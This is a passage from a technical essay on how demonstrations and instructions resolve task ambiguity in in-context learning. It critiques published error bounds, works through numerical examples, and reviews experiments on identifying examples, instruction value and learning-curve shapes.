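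This agrees with the claim that examples reduce ambiguity, but it is weak evidence for the product rule, because Bayes' rule also predicts a fall and Jiang did not compare the speed of the fall with the predicted product. The noisiest language he describes has an ε of only 0.11. If that 0.11 were split equally among the five rival intentions, two messages would leave an ambiguity of about 0.003, below the 0.012 that the product rule predicts. The rule would then appear to hold as an upper bound, even though it fails when there is only one rival. The six intentions are also equally common in the long run, so the test could not show the effect of an uneven prior.

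Another difference between the language and the theory is that all the messages share one intention in the theory. In the language, the writer keeps the same intention after each message with probability one half and otherwise moves to the next of the six. Even a predictor that knew every earlier intention would therefore be unsure of the next one until it saw some letters of the new message.

### When one task is more common than another

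Uneven priors can make the product rule fail even more badly. Suppose the intended task has a prior of 0.9, its only rival has 0.1, and each example alone lowers the intended task's probability to 0.6. Each example is then evidence for the rival, even though the intended task is still more probable after either one. This could happen if a writer wanted any related word and the first two pairs happened to be opposites.

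The prior odds against the intended task are 1 to 9. One example raises them sixfold, to 2 to 3, and a second raises them sixfold again, to 4 to 1. The intended task now has probability 0.2, so its ambiguity in Jiang's sense is 0.8. The ambiguity after one example was 0.4, so the product rule gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, for two.

Multiplying odds instead of ambiguities also gives the wrong answer. The odds after each example alone are 2/3, and their product, 4/9, still favours the intended task. But each factor includes the prior odds of 1/9, which should be counted only once. Dividing 4/9 by 1/9 gives the correct odds of 4, which favour the rival. In general, with a single rival and m examples, the prior odds have to be divided out m − 1 times.

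The product rule can also overestimate the remaining ambiguity. If the intended task has a prior of only 0.1, an example that raises its probability to 0.6 multiplies the odds in its favour by 13.5. A second example of equal strength raises the probability to 0.95, which leaves an ambiguity of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 under the product rule.

An example's ambiguity therefore depends partly on the prior, so it doesn't measure how informative the example is. An example with an ambiguity of 0.4 is evidence for a rare task but against a common one.

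Jiao and colleagues criticise Jiang's result because it implies that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, which observations often contradict. They attribute this conflict to his omission of prior imbalance. That explains the 0.9 case, but the product rule also fails with equal priors when an example fits a rival task better than the intended one, as in the last row of the table.

### The bound with prior imbalance

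Jiao and colleagues replace the product rule with a theorem that includes the prior. For a prompt with m demonstrations and a query x, it bounds the error in the trained model's probability for an answer y:

|p̂(y | prompt) − p(y | x, θ_x)| ≤ E_pre + rφ + (e^(2nφ) · c · ε)^m · A(x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_x | the dominant task given the query alone |
| A(x) | the ambiguity of the query alone |
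| E_pre | the pre-training error, the same two terms as in the zero-shot bound |
| r | the length of the answer in tokens |
| n | the maximum length of a document in tokens |
| φ | the most that text before a delimiter can change the log probability of a later token, once the task is known |
| c | the prior imbalance, the largest ratio between the priors of any two tasks |
| ε | the largest odds against θ_x from any single demonstration, divided by 1 − A(x) |

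In this theorem ε comes from odds, so it is not the same as Jiang's ε. If A(e_i) is the ambiguity of the i-th demonstration alone, then

ε = [1 / (1 − A(x))] · max_i [A(e_i) / (1 − A(e_i))]

For example, suppose the query has an ambiguity of 0.4 and each demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.1. Suppose also that the most common task is twice as common as the rarest, and that examples do not influence one another, so φ is zero. Then ε is (1/0.6) × (1/9), or 0.185, and cε is 0.37. The task term is 0.4 with no demonstrations, 0.15 with one, 0.055 with two and 0.020 with three. More demonstrations do not reduce E_pre or rφ.

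The theorem makes four assumptions. The demonstrations and the query all share one task, and that task is dominant for the query and each demonstration taken separately. Delimiters, such as semicolons or line breaks, come from special tasks. Text before a delimiter has only a small effect, measured by φ, on what follows. The constant c is finite.

### How the proof works

1. Jiao and colleagues split the error into three gaps. The first lies between the trained model and the ideal predictor, both reading the full prompt, and E_pre limits it. The next lies between the ideal predictor and the same predictor told the task. The last lies between reading the full prompt and reading only the query, when the predictor knows the task in both cases. Each answer token adds at most about φ to this last gap, which gives rφ.
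2. As in the zero-shot proof, the middle gap is at most the total posterior of the rival tasks. That total is at most the odds against θ_x.
3. The odds contain the probability of the whole prompt under each task. Using the assumption about delimiters, they break this probability into separate factors for the query and each demonstration. They allow a factor of e^(2nφ) per demonstration for the error this causes.
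4. They want to write each factor in terms of the demonstration's ambiguity, which includes the prior. This adds one surplus copy of the prior ratio for each demonstration. They compensate by multiplying the bound by c for each of them.
5. They replace the sum of products with the product of sums, as Jiang did. Each sum is now the odds against θ_x from a single piece of text, and they keep these odds as A/(1 − A) instead of rounding them down to A.

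Before the final simplification, the bound on the odds is

e^(2nmφ) · c^m · [A(x) / (1 − A(x))] · Π_i [A(e_i) / (1 − A(e_i))]

This bound is exact in the 0.9 case. Suppose the examples are independent, so φ is zero, and the query reveals nothing, so the odds against the intended task stay at 1/9. The prior imbalance c is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the odds from each demonstration are 2/3. With two demonstrations, the bound is 1/9 × (9 × 2/3)², or 4. This equals the true odds against the intended task, which has a probability of 0.2. The bound is exact because there is only one rival and the intended task is the more common of the two, so multiplying by c cancels the extra copy of the prior in each demonstration's odds.

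Jiao and colleagues make two further replacements to get from this expression to the theorem, and both loosen the bound. They use the worst demonstration in place of every demonstration, and they raise the query's factor 1/(1 − A(x)) to the power m, although it occurs only once in the proof. Suppose that tasks are equally common, the query has an ambiguity of 0.2, nine demonstrations have 0.1 and a tenth has 0.6. The expression above gives odds of about one in a billion. In the theorem, the tenth demonstration sets ε to 1.875 for all ten, and the task term is about 107. The error cannot exceed one, so the theorem gives no useful bound for this prompt.

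### The threshold

The task term shrinks only if e^(2nφ) · c · ε is below one. When φ is zero, ε must be below 1/c, which Jiao and colleagues call the disambiguation threshold. If c is 9 and the query's ambiguity is 0.1, each demonstration must have an ambiguity below about 0.09.

A threshold of this kind makes sense because a demonstration that lowers the intended task's probability below its prior is evidence against that task. When the prior is 0.9, each demonstration in the unsimplified bound multiplies the odds against the intended task by 9 times the odds against it given that demonstration alone. The demonstration therefore helps only if its own odds are below 1/9, which means an ambiguity below 0.1, so it must by itself raise the intended task's probability above 0.9.

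The threshold is much too strict when the intended task is rare. Suppose the intended task has a prior of 0.1, its only rival has 0.9, and the query and one demonstration each alone would raise the intended task's probability to 0.6. The true ambiguity after both is about 0.05, as calculated above. But c is still 9, so the unsimplified bound on the odds against the intended task is 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4. The bound is loose because the correction assumes the intended task is as overrepresented as possible, while here it is underrepresented.

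Even a task unrelated to the prompt can make the bound far too loose, because c is taken over every pair of tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally common and a third is a thousand times rarer. Each demonstration, taken alone, gives the intended task a probability of about 0.8 and its common rival about 0.2, so the true odds against the intended task fall fourfold with each one. But the prior imbalance is 1,000, so the theorem's bound grows by a factor of at least 250 with each demonstration.

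The factor c^m comes from writing the bound in terms of ambiguities, and Bayes' rule does not require it. The bound in the March 2026 paper by Tong and colleagues contains the largest ratio of a rival's prior to the intended task's prior, which multiplies the whole error only once, however many demonstrations there are. A rival's rarity does not loosen this bound, since it only makes that rival's ratio smaller. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a task a thousand times rarer needed only five more examples.

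*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) bounds the distance between the posterior and the true task by a quantity that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is a slower, power-law rate. The prior again enters the bound only once, through log(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the true task, so reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the bound. The paper concludes that a model learns unfamiliar tasks from a prompt faster if its pre-training gives more probability to tasks far from the common ones.

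### When the examples must overturn the first guess

In the theorem, the target θ_x is the task that the query alone makes most probable. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the most useful demonstrations, those that move the model to a different task. In the earlier Einstein example, the query "Albert Einstein was" gave a posterior of 0.5 to naming a profession and 0.3 to naming a nationality. A user who wants nationalities might add "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". This demonstration has a different dominant task from the query, which violates the theorem's assumption that the two match, and the theorem would measure the error against the profession task anyway. The theorem also does not apply to GPT-4 on biased addition, because a plain addition question makes ordinary addition the dominant task.

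The algebra still holds if we replace θ_x with the intended task throughout and each ambiguity with one minus that task's posterior, because none of the five steps requires the target to be the most probable task. Step 2 holds for any task with a positive posterior, and the other steps only rearrange probabilities or allow for φ and c. The odds against the intended task after the query can then be above one, so demonstrations have to bring them down.

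In the Einstein example, the odds against nationality are 7 to 3 after the query. If all tasks are equally common, φ is zero, and each of two demonstrations alone gives nationality a probability of 0.9, then the odds against nationality after both demonstrations are at most 7/3 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 0.029. Its probability is therefore at least 0.97.

This works only if the query's odds are not raised to the power m. If the query leaves the intended task with a probability of 0.01, the factor 1/(1 − A) is 100. In the theorem's final form, each demonstration would add another factor of 100, so each demonstration with odds of 1/9 would multiply the bound by about 11. In the unsimplified form, the query contributes odds of 99 only once, and four such demonstrations reduce them to about 0.015.

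### Dependence between examples

The factor e^(2nφ) allows for one example influencing the next even when the reader knows the task. It grows with the maximum document length n, so long contexts require a very small φ. With n at 8,000 tokens and cε at 0.5, the base is below one only if e^(16,000φ) is below 2, which requires φ to be below about 0.00004. Given the task, earlier examples can then change the probability of a later token by at most about 0.004%.

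Ordinary text is unlikely to meet this condition. If a list of people and their professions has already mentioned Marie Curie, the next entry is less likely to be Marie Curie again, and the drop is far larger than a few thousandths of a percent. Under the theorem, a longer maximum document length also weakens the guarantee for a given short prompt.

The limit on φ is this strict largely because of how Jiao and colleagues count tokens. In step 3, they allow n tokens' worth of change for every demonstration, although all the demonstrations together have to fit into n tokens. If they counted only the T tokens in a demonstration, its factor would be e^(2Tφ). For T = 10 and cε = 0.5, φ could then be as large as 0.035, about 800 times the earlier limit, and this limit would no longer depend on the maximum document length.

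The separate term rφ, which no number of demonstrations can remove, would then become the main constraint. For a ten-token answer, it allows an error of about 0.35 when φ is 0.035 and about 0.01 when φ is 0.001.

### Several rivals at once

The bound can grow even when tasks are equally common, examples are independent and every demonstration favours the intended task. Suppose there are three tasks, and each demonstration alone gives the intended one a posterior of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds of each rival against the intended task by 0.75, so after m demonstrations the total odds against the intended task are 2 × 0.75^m.

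Each demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.6, so its odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The proof multiplies the bound by 1.5 for each demonstration. The table assumes that the query reveals nothing about the task.

| Demonstrations | True odds against the intended task | True ambiguity | Bound on the odds in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 4.5 |
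| 5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 115 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 6,650 |

The difference comes from step 5, which replaces a sum of products with a product of sums. For the two demonstrations in the third row, the product of sums is (0.3 + 0.3)², or 0.36. Half of this, 0.3² + 0.3², is the probability that both demonstrations come from the same rival. The other half comes from combinations in which the two demonstrations come from different rivals, which the theory rules out because all the demonstrations share a single task. With more demonstrations, these impossible combinations soon make up nearly the whole total.

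The bound becomes looser when there are many possible tasks. If a demonstration gives the intended task a probability of 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over 600 rivals, each rival is only 1/400 as probable as the intended task. A second demonstration like it reduces the total odds of the rivals against the intended task to about 0.004, so two demonstrations are enough to identify the task. The bound in the proof still grows by a factor of 1.5 with each demonstration.

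A growing upper bound therefore doesn't show that demonstrations are harmful. In the 0.9 case, the bound grows because the examples are evidence against the intended task, but in the three-task case, it grows only because of the inequality. The theorem can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't explain why demonstrations sometimes lower a model's accuracy. It only gives a condition that guarantees the task term will shrink.

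We can avoid both c and the loss from step 5 by bounding the likelihood ratios directly. Let ρ be the largest value, over all rivals and all the demonstrations in the prompt, of a demonstration's probability under the rival divided by its probability under the intended task. With independent examples, each demonstration multiplies the odds of every rival by at most ρ, so

odds after m demonstrations ≤ odds after the query × ρ^m

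This gives the exact odds in every case above where each demonstration affects the rivals equally. For the three tasks, ρ is 0.75. For the common intended task, it is 6, and the odds rise; for the rare one, it is 1/13.5. The prior enters the calculation once, through the odds after the query. But ρ is harder to estimate than ambiguity because it requires the probability of the demonstration under each task.

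### Examples with reasoning steps

Jiao and colleagues extend the theorem to chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes reasoning steps as well as an answer. They treat a solution as a sequence of tasks, one for each step, such as multiplying and then subtracting. They assume that any two plausible sequences differ in at least K steps, and their task term becomes C · (e^(2nφ) · c₁ · ε)^(mK), where c₁ limits the imbalance between sequences and between the tasks possible at each step. The exponent is mK instead of m because each demonstration offers K chances to tell the right sequence from a wrong one. With K = 3, one demonstration would reduce the power term as much as three would with K = 1. However, C grows with every demonstration because it contains c₂^−(m+1), where c₂ is the lowest probability that any compatible task gives to a demonstration's question. If φ is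 0, c₁ε is 0.1, K is 2 and c₂ is 0.001, a further demonstration multiplies the power term by 0.01 and C by 1,000, so the task term grows tenfold. Questions of more than a few words usually have probabilities far below 0.001. Jiao and colleagues describe C as approaching one when dependence and ambiguity vanish, but the factor c₂^−(m+1) remains even then. The bound also has a term for the difference between the task sequences in pre-training and those in the prompt. The theorem multiplies this difference by the inverse of the prompt's probability, which is enormous for any prompt of realistic length.

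*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a later review by Jiao and colleagues, states both results more cautiously. For ordinary demonstrations, it keeps the same task term, with the same c and the same requirement that the query and every demonstration share a dominant task. It adds that the bound decays exponentially only if the base stays below one as demonstrations are added within the context limit. Adding a demonstration can raise the base but never lower it, because ε depends on the worst demonstration. For reasoning steps, the review drops the exponent mK. Its bound contains only the posterior probability that the intended sequence of tasks is wrong, without a rate at which further demonstrations reduce it. The review also notes that the factor multiplying the difference in task sequences can be large when the prompt is rare.

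## Which examples settle the task, and when is an instruction worth more?

A demonstration helps a model choose between two tasks only if it is an identifying demonstration, meaning that the two tasks would give different answers to its input. A prompt can contain many demonstrations but no identifying ones, in which case the model has to rely on whichever task was more probable beforehand. A written instruction can identify the task instead, but its value depends on how precise it is and how likely it is to be right.

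### Examples that fit more than one task

In their October 2026 paper, Tong and colleagues give the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA →". The two pairs fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but the first rule gives Washington for the USA and the second gives New York. Each pair is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even fifty more like it would not change the odds. Either "Australia → Sydney" or "Turkey → Istanbul" alone would nearly rule out the capitals rule, because neither city is a capital.

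An example distinguishes the intended task from some alternatives, but not necessarily from others. Sydney and Istanbul, for instance, also fit "name the best-known city". The same ambiguity can arise when the writer wants addition but the prompt shows only pairs of numbers and their results.

| Input | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
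| 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 5 | 9 | −1 | 20 |

The example (0, 0) → 0 fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, so no number of copies can separate them. The example (2, 2) → 4 rules out only subtraction, and (3, 0) → 3 rules out only multiplication, so together they leave addition. The example (4, 5) → 9 rules out both on its own.

### Varying the share of identifying examples

Tong and colleagues tested this case in an experiment. The three tasks are equally probable in advance, and addition is the true one. All results are remainders after division by 17, so answers run from 0 to 16. Each example uses either the input (0, 0) or one of the 242 inputs, out of 289, on which all three answers differ. They vary the share of examples that use these identifying inputs.

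Each answer is right with probability 0.95 and is otherwise one of the other sixteen numbers, chosen at random. The correct sum for an identifying input has probability 0.95 under addition and 0.05/16, or about 0.003, under each rival, so one such example multiplies the odds of addition over each rival by 304. Rarely, a mistake matches a rival's answer, which divides the odds of addition over that rival by 304. On average, an identifying example adds 5.41 to the log odds and (0, 0) adds nothing, so the average evidence per example is 5.41 times the share of identifying examples.

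The table shows the probability left on the two wrong tasks, first for the ideal predictor, averaged over 2,000 prompts, and then for small transformers that Tong and colleagues trained on the same three tasks.

| Error (%) by number of examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, no identifying examples | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Ideal predictor, 25% identifying | 50.3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
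| Ideal predictor, 50% identifying | 35.4 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Ideal predictor, all identifying | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Trained transformers, 25% identifying | 66.0 | 62.9 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| Trained transformers, all identifying | 49.9 | 34.7 | 18.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

A single identifying example leaves less error than eight examples of which, on average, a quarter are identifying. For those mixed prompts, the average evidence per example overstates how quickly error falls. It is 1.35, which would cut the odds against addition by about 74% with each example, but the average error falls by only about 24%. This is because one correctly answered identifying example practically settles the task, and the predictor has no evidence about the task until it sees one. About 10% of eight-example prompts contain no such example, and these prompts account for most of the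 remaining error.

The trained transformers also did better with a larger share of identifying examples, but they used the evidence much less efficiently than the ideal predictor. After one identifying example, their error was 50%, compared with 4% for the ideal predictor.

### Default preferences when the examples leave a choice

If every example fits two tasks equally well, the examples cannot change the odds between them, and the model's answers show which task had the better odds from the start. Two early studies tested models and people with such examples.

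Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) introduced a benchmark called AmbiBench in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Every input is a short sentence with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The reader must answer X or Y depending on one of the features, without knowing which. The benchmark has six features in three pairs. The researchers gave people the same prompts as the models and recruited a new person for each prompt, so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

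One part of the test used two examples, one labelled X and one labelled Y, which were not enough to identify the feature. When an instruction named the feature, people answered perfectly on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did nearly as well. All the other models did poorly, including the largest GPT-3 model without training on human feedback. When the instruction did not name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected. The exception was the task of spotting a "not" in the sentence, on which people still scored 100%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, find negation especially salient.

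Another part of the study gave no instruction and increased the number of examples from zero to twenty. Text-davinci-002 was clearly more accurate than the human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, because the participants may have been tired or distracted by the end of a twenty-example session. All the models fell well short of an ideal reader that answers perfectly as soon as the examples determine the feature. If the two features vary independently, half of the examples after the first separate them, so that reader needs three examples on average.

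The researchers then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and did better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The ambiguity of the training prompts therefore seems to have helped, although the test tasks were very similar in form to the training tasks.

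Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used more natural text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one prompt, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, and all those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Each prompt had 16 examples. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 cases where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and a score of 50% meant that it preferred neither rule.

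Both GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative, including the length of the review and its final punctuation. Neither had a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and, for example, the religion it mentioned. On questions about pairs of texts, GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

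They then tried to steer the models towards the less obvious rule, such as length or punctuation. The table gives the percentage of test cases where the model followed that rule, averaged over datasets.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction that states the rule | 44.5 | 54.7 |
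| An explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Some identifying examples | 65.5 | 51.6 |

For text-davinci-002, identifying examples were the least effective of the four changes. They raised the figure by 21 points, but only to about 50%, so on average the model ended up with no preference between the rules. In Bayesian terms, its prior for sentiment and similar rules was strong enough to withstand some evidence against them. The instruction did not help GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, so the instruction's value evidently depended on whether the model had learned to use instructions.

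### How an instruction enters the odds

The March 2026 paper by Tong and colleagues puts instructions into the same calculation as examples. If the parts of the prompt are independent given the task, the odds of the intended task against a rival are

posterior odds = prior odds × instruction ratio × query ratio × example 1 ratio × … × example m ratio

Each ratio is the likelihood ratio for that part of the prompt. The query ratio is included because the input itself may hint at the task. For instance, a film review is more likely in a sentiment task than in a translation task. The prior, the instruction and the query each contribute one factor however long the prompt is, while every added example contributes another.

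Suppose a prompt writes "×" but gives sums as answers, and "×" is a thousand times more probable in a multiplication task than in an addition task. Suppose also that the two tasks are equally common and the query favours neither. The odds for addition then start at 1 to 1,000, and examples with the input (0, 0) don't change them, however many there are. One identifying example from the experiment above, with a ratio of 304, raises the odds to about 0.3 to 1, and a second raises them to 92 to 1.

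The same formula gives the number of examples equivalent to a correct instruction. An instruction that favours the intended task a thousandfold is equivalent to about five examples that each favour it fourfold, but only about 1.2 examples that each favour it 304-fold. If the available examples do not distinguish the tasks, no number of them can replace the instruction. An instruction is therefore most useful when examples that identify the task are rare.

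Tong and colleagues prove that, for the ideal predictor, the instruction matters less as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, the predictions under any two instructions differ by at most 2βe^(−αm), where m is the number of examples. In the proof, α is half the divergence between the intended task and its closest rival, so when the examples fit many tasks, α is small and the bound shrinks slowly. The result does not cover the case where every example has a different wrong instruction.

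### Instructions that training never paired with the task

Some instructions may never have appeared with the intended task in training, such as "revert" for drafting a reply. Another example is "operation: Atlas", which a company might put on every record in a prompt even though the name means nothing outside its own systems. For such instructions, the October paper relies on its assumption that the model extends its scores smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones.

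Under that assumption, the error is roughly at most

β · exp(−αm + L · distance)

The distance is how far the instruction lies from a familiar one in the model's internal representation, and L is how sharply the scores can change between the two. An unfamiliar instruction therefore creates a fixed disadvantage, which takes about L × distance/α additional examples to overcome. Examples that identify the task make α larger, so fewer are needed. Nobody can calculate this number for a real model, because L depends on the network and on the competing tasks.

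The penalty grows if the instructions vary. Tong and colleagues consider a prompt in which most examples have the correct label "sentiment" but a few have typing errors, such as "sentimnet" and "sentimemt". Each new misspelling can add a penalty, and the model still identifies the task if their total grows more slowly than the evidence from the examples. In the extreme case, every example has a separate private label, such as "triage_acme" or "route_7G", and the theory offers no general guarantee.

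The distinction assumes that a model treats repeated copies of one instruction as a single piece of evidence. Tong and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on prompts in which every example was (0, 0) → 0, so only the instructions could reveal the task. When the training data mixed copied and independent instructions, the models' predictions depended on the number of distinct instructions, and not detectably on how many times each appeared. But the effect was very small. Replacing instructions that favoured addition with ones that favoured subtraction shifted the log odds by about 0.0003 for each distinct instruction, compared with about 2.6 under Bayes' rule.

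### Measuring an instruction in examples

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines the value of an instruction as the number of extra examples that would lower the error by the same amount. If four examples and an instruction give the same error as fourteen examples alone, the instruction is worth ten examples when added to those four.

They calculate this value exactly in a simple numerical setting. A task is a rule with five hidden weights, and an example consists of five input numbers and their weighted sum, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Before the prompt, each weight has a variance of 10. A description is a guess at all five weights. Its specificity is one divided by the variance of the true weights around the guess, so a guess that is typically off by 0.1 has a specificity of 100, and one that is off by 1 has a specificity of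 1. Its reliability is the probability that it is about the right task. A description of the wrong task, such as an outdated instruction, carries no information.

A fully reliable description with specificity c gives an average squared prediction error of 5/c without any examples. With t examples, no description and nothing known in advance, the error is 5/(t − 6). These are equal when t = c + 6, so a description with a specificity of 100 is worth 106 examples. To be worth the thousand examples in the title, a description would have to place each weight within about 0.03 of its true value.

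| Description | Value with no examples | Value after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 100, always right | 106 | 103 |
| Specificity 100, right nine times in ten | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Specificity about 0.52, always right | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Specificity 100 for three of the five weights, always right | 3.2 | 44.0 |

If the precise description has a one-in-ten chance of being irrelevant, it is worth 4.7 examples instead of 106. With no examples to check the description against, the ideal predictor has to allow for that chance, and its error cannot go below 9.5. The error would be 50 with no information and 0.05 with a fully reliable description. Making the description more specific does not help, because the 9.5 comes from not knowing whether the description applies.

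Examples remove most of this penalty by showing whether the description fits. After 100 examples, the unreliable description is worth 83.5 more examples. The vague description has the same value at the start, but examples soon supply everything it contained. The partial description also gains value. At first, most of the error comes from the two weights it leaves open, but once examples have determined those, its precise information about the other three matters more.

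### Whether language models use precise instructions

Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models on a task with a known best answer. The prompt lists a few numbers drawn from a distribution with a hidden average and a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next one. A description gives a likely value for the hidden average and a standard deviation for how far off that value may be. When that standard deviation is 10, the description is as informative as (60/10)², or 36, of the numbers.

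The researchers ran most models both with reasoning, where the model works through the problem before answering, and without it. The table gives the median value of the description over prompts with one, two and four numbers, for the two models they tested in every condition. For the last column, the prompt correctly stated that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Value of the description, in examples | Always right | Right nine times in ten |
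|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 35 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 10 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 35 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 5.8 | 1.0 |

With reasoning, both models gained almost exactly the ideal value from the description. Without reasoning, no model reached a third of that value, even though the prompt stated the precision in both cases. The results for the unreliable description also show that the models with reasoning checked it against the numbers, because a predictor that kept a 90% belief in the description regardless of the numbers would have gained only 0.3 examples from it.

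These prompts stated precision and reliability as figures, which ordinary instructions rarely do. Even small changes in wording had large effects. When the description gave the average as "about" some value, "give or take" 60, the ideal weight on that stated average after four numbers was 0.20, if the 60 is a standard deviation. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it a weight of 0.72, even with reasoning.

A further experiment came closer to the latent-task theories by using instructions in words and a finite list of tasks. In its scenario, a company sorts messages into folders A and B by two of six properties, such as whether the message requests a payment or has a deadline within a day, giving 60 possible rules. A broad note names one of the two properties, leaving 20 rules. A specific note names both and fixes one of them, leaving two.

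The broad note is worth nothing without sorted messages, because it cuts the 60 rules to 20 but leaves each message's chance of going into A at one in four. Alongside four sorted messages, it is worth 1.8 additional messages. The specific note is worth 3.7 messages on its own and 11.4 alongside two sorted messages, because the note leaves only two rules for those messages to distinguish. With two sorted messages, the specific note was worth 9.9 messages to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both using reasoning.

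### Choosing the examples

Examples drawn at random from ordinary cases may include no identifying ones. If one case in ten separates the intended task from its closest rival, eight random examples contain none of these cases 43% of the time, and sixteen contain none 19% of the time. It is safer to list the tasks that a model might confuse with the intended one, look for inputs on which their answers differ from the intended task's, and choose examples that together exclude every rival. A second identifying example guards against a mistake in the first. In the arithmetic experiment, adding one reduced the ideal predictor's error from 4.1% to 0.7%.

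Tong and colleagues compared identifying and ambiguous examples on two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. In one task the model had to name the sport associated with a country, and in the other the person associated with a company, such as its founder. Each task had ten examples of each kind, and the test questions were the same for both. In the sports task, an identifying example might pair a country with its distinctive national sport, while an ambiguous one used a sport that several rules could explain.

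| Accuracy (%), ambiguous / identifying examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30-billion-weight model | 12 / 18 | 15 / 41 | 16 / 56 |
| Sports, 235-billion-weight model | 27 / 42 | 27 / 54 | 20 / 60 |
| People, 30-billion-weight model | 74 / 91 | 78 / 95 | 82 / 99 |
| People, 235-billion-weight model | 71 / 94 | 71 / 93 | 65 / 85 |

Examples that identified the task gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every comparison. On the sports task, two of them gave both models higher accuracy than eight ambiguous ones. The gap grew with the number of examples only on the sports task, although Tong and colleagues say that it generally does. On the people task it stayed at about 17 to 23 points, and the larger model became less accurate with eight examples from either pool.

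The experiment doesn't show that ambiguity alone caused the difference. The two pools also contained different sports and people, and some examples might help because their answers resemble the test answers. The arithmetic experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters know exactly how much each example reveals, but it uses small transformers trained for the experiment.

Examples may not be enough when a model strongly prefers another rule. In tests by Si and colleagues, label words and explanations moved text-davinci-002 further than examples that identified the rule did, and all three can go in the same prompt. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding examples to any instruction that might be wrong. These examples check the instruction only if its likely alternatives would give different answers on them. In the message-sorting test, a specific note with a 50% chance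 of being wrong was worth 1.3 sorted messages on its own and 5.0 when combined with four sorted messages.

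## Does error fall exponentially or as a power law?

In the ambiguity bounds, the number of demonstrations m is an exponent. A term such as ε^m shrinks by the same factor with every added example, which is exponential decay. In a power law, m^(−α), m is the base, and the error falls by the same fraction each time m doubles. The two are easy to confuse because ε^m is a power of ε, and with m fixed it would be a power law in ε. A learning curve varies the number of examples, so ε^m is exponential there. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces many disputes over the two terms to writers who don't specify what is varying.

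The two invented curves below agree at two examples and again at eight.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, error in % | 40 | 32 | 20 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.00002 |
| Power law, error in % | 40 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 5 |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment that stopped at eight examples, but at 32 examples the power law leaves eight times as much error as the exponential. Halving the error always takes six more examples on the exponential curve, whereas on the power-law curve, where α is one half, it takes four times as many examples as before.

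Psychologists have proposed the same two descriptions of how people improve with practice, and *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) derives both from one equation. If a learner closes a fixed share of the remaining gap per unit of time, the gap shrinks exponentially. If that share falls over time, the gap can shrink as a power law. In the table, each example on the exponential curve removes 11% of the remaining error. On the power-law curve, the tenth example removes about 5% and the hundredth about 0.5%.

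### A continuous range of tasks

The exponential bounds require every alternative task to be at least some fixed distance from the true task, but in a continuous range of tasks, alternatives can be arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose a task multiplies its input by a slope w and adds noise with a variance of 1, and the inputs have an average square of 1. A rival slope that differs from w by h has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of h²/2. If the two slopes start out equally probable, reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favor of w takes about 4.6/(h²/2) examples, which is about nine when h is 1 and 920 when h is 0.1. Each rival's probability decays exponentially, but a rival ten times closer to w takes a hundred times as many examples to exclude.

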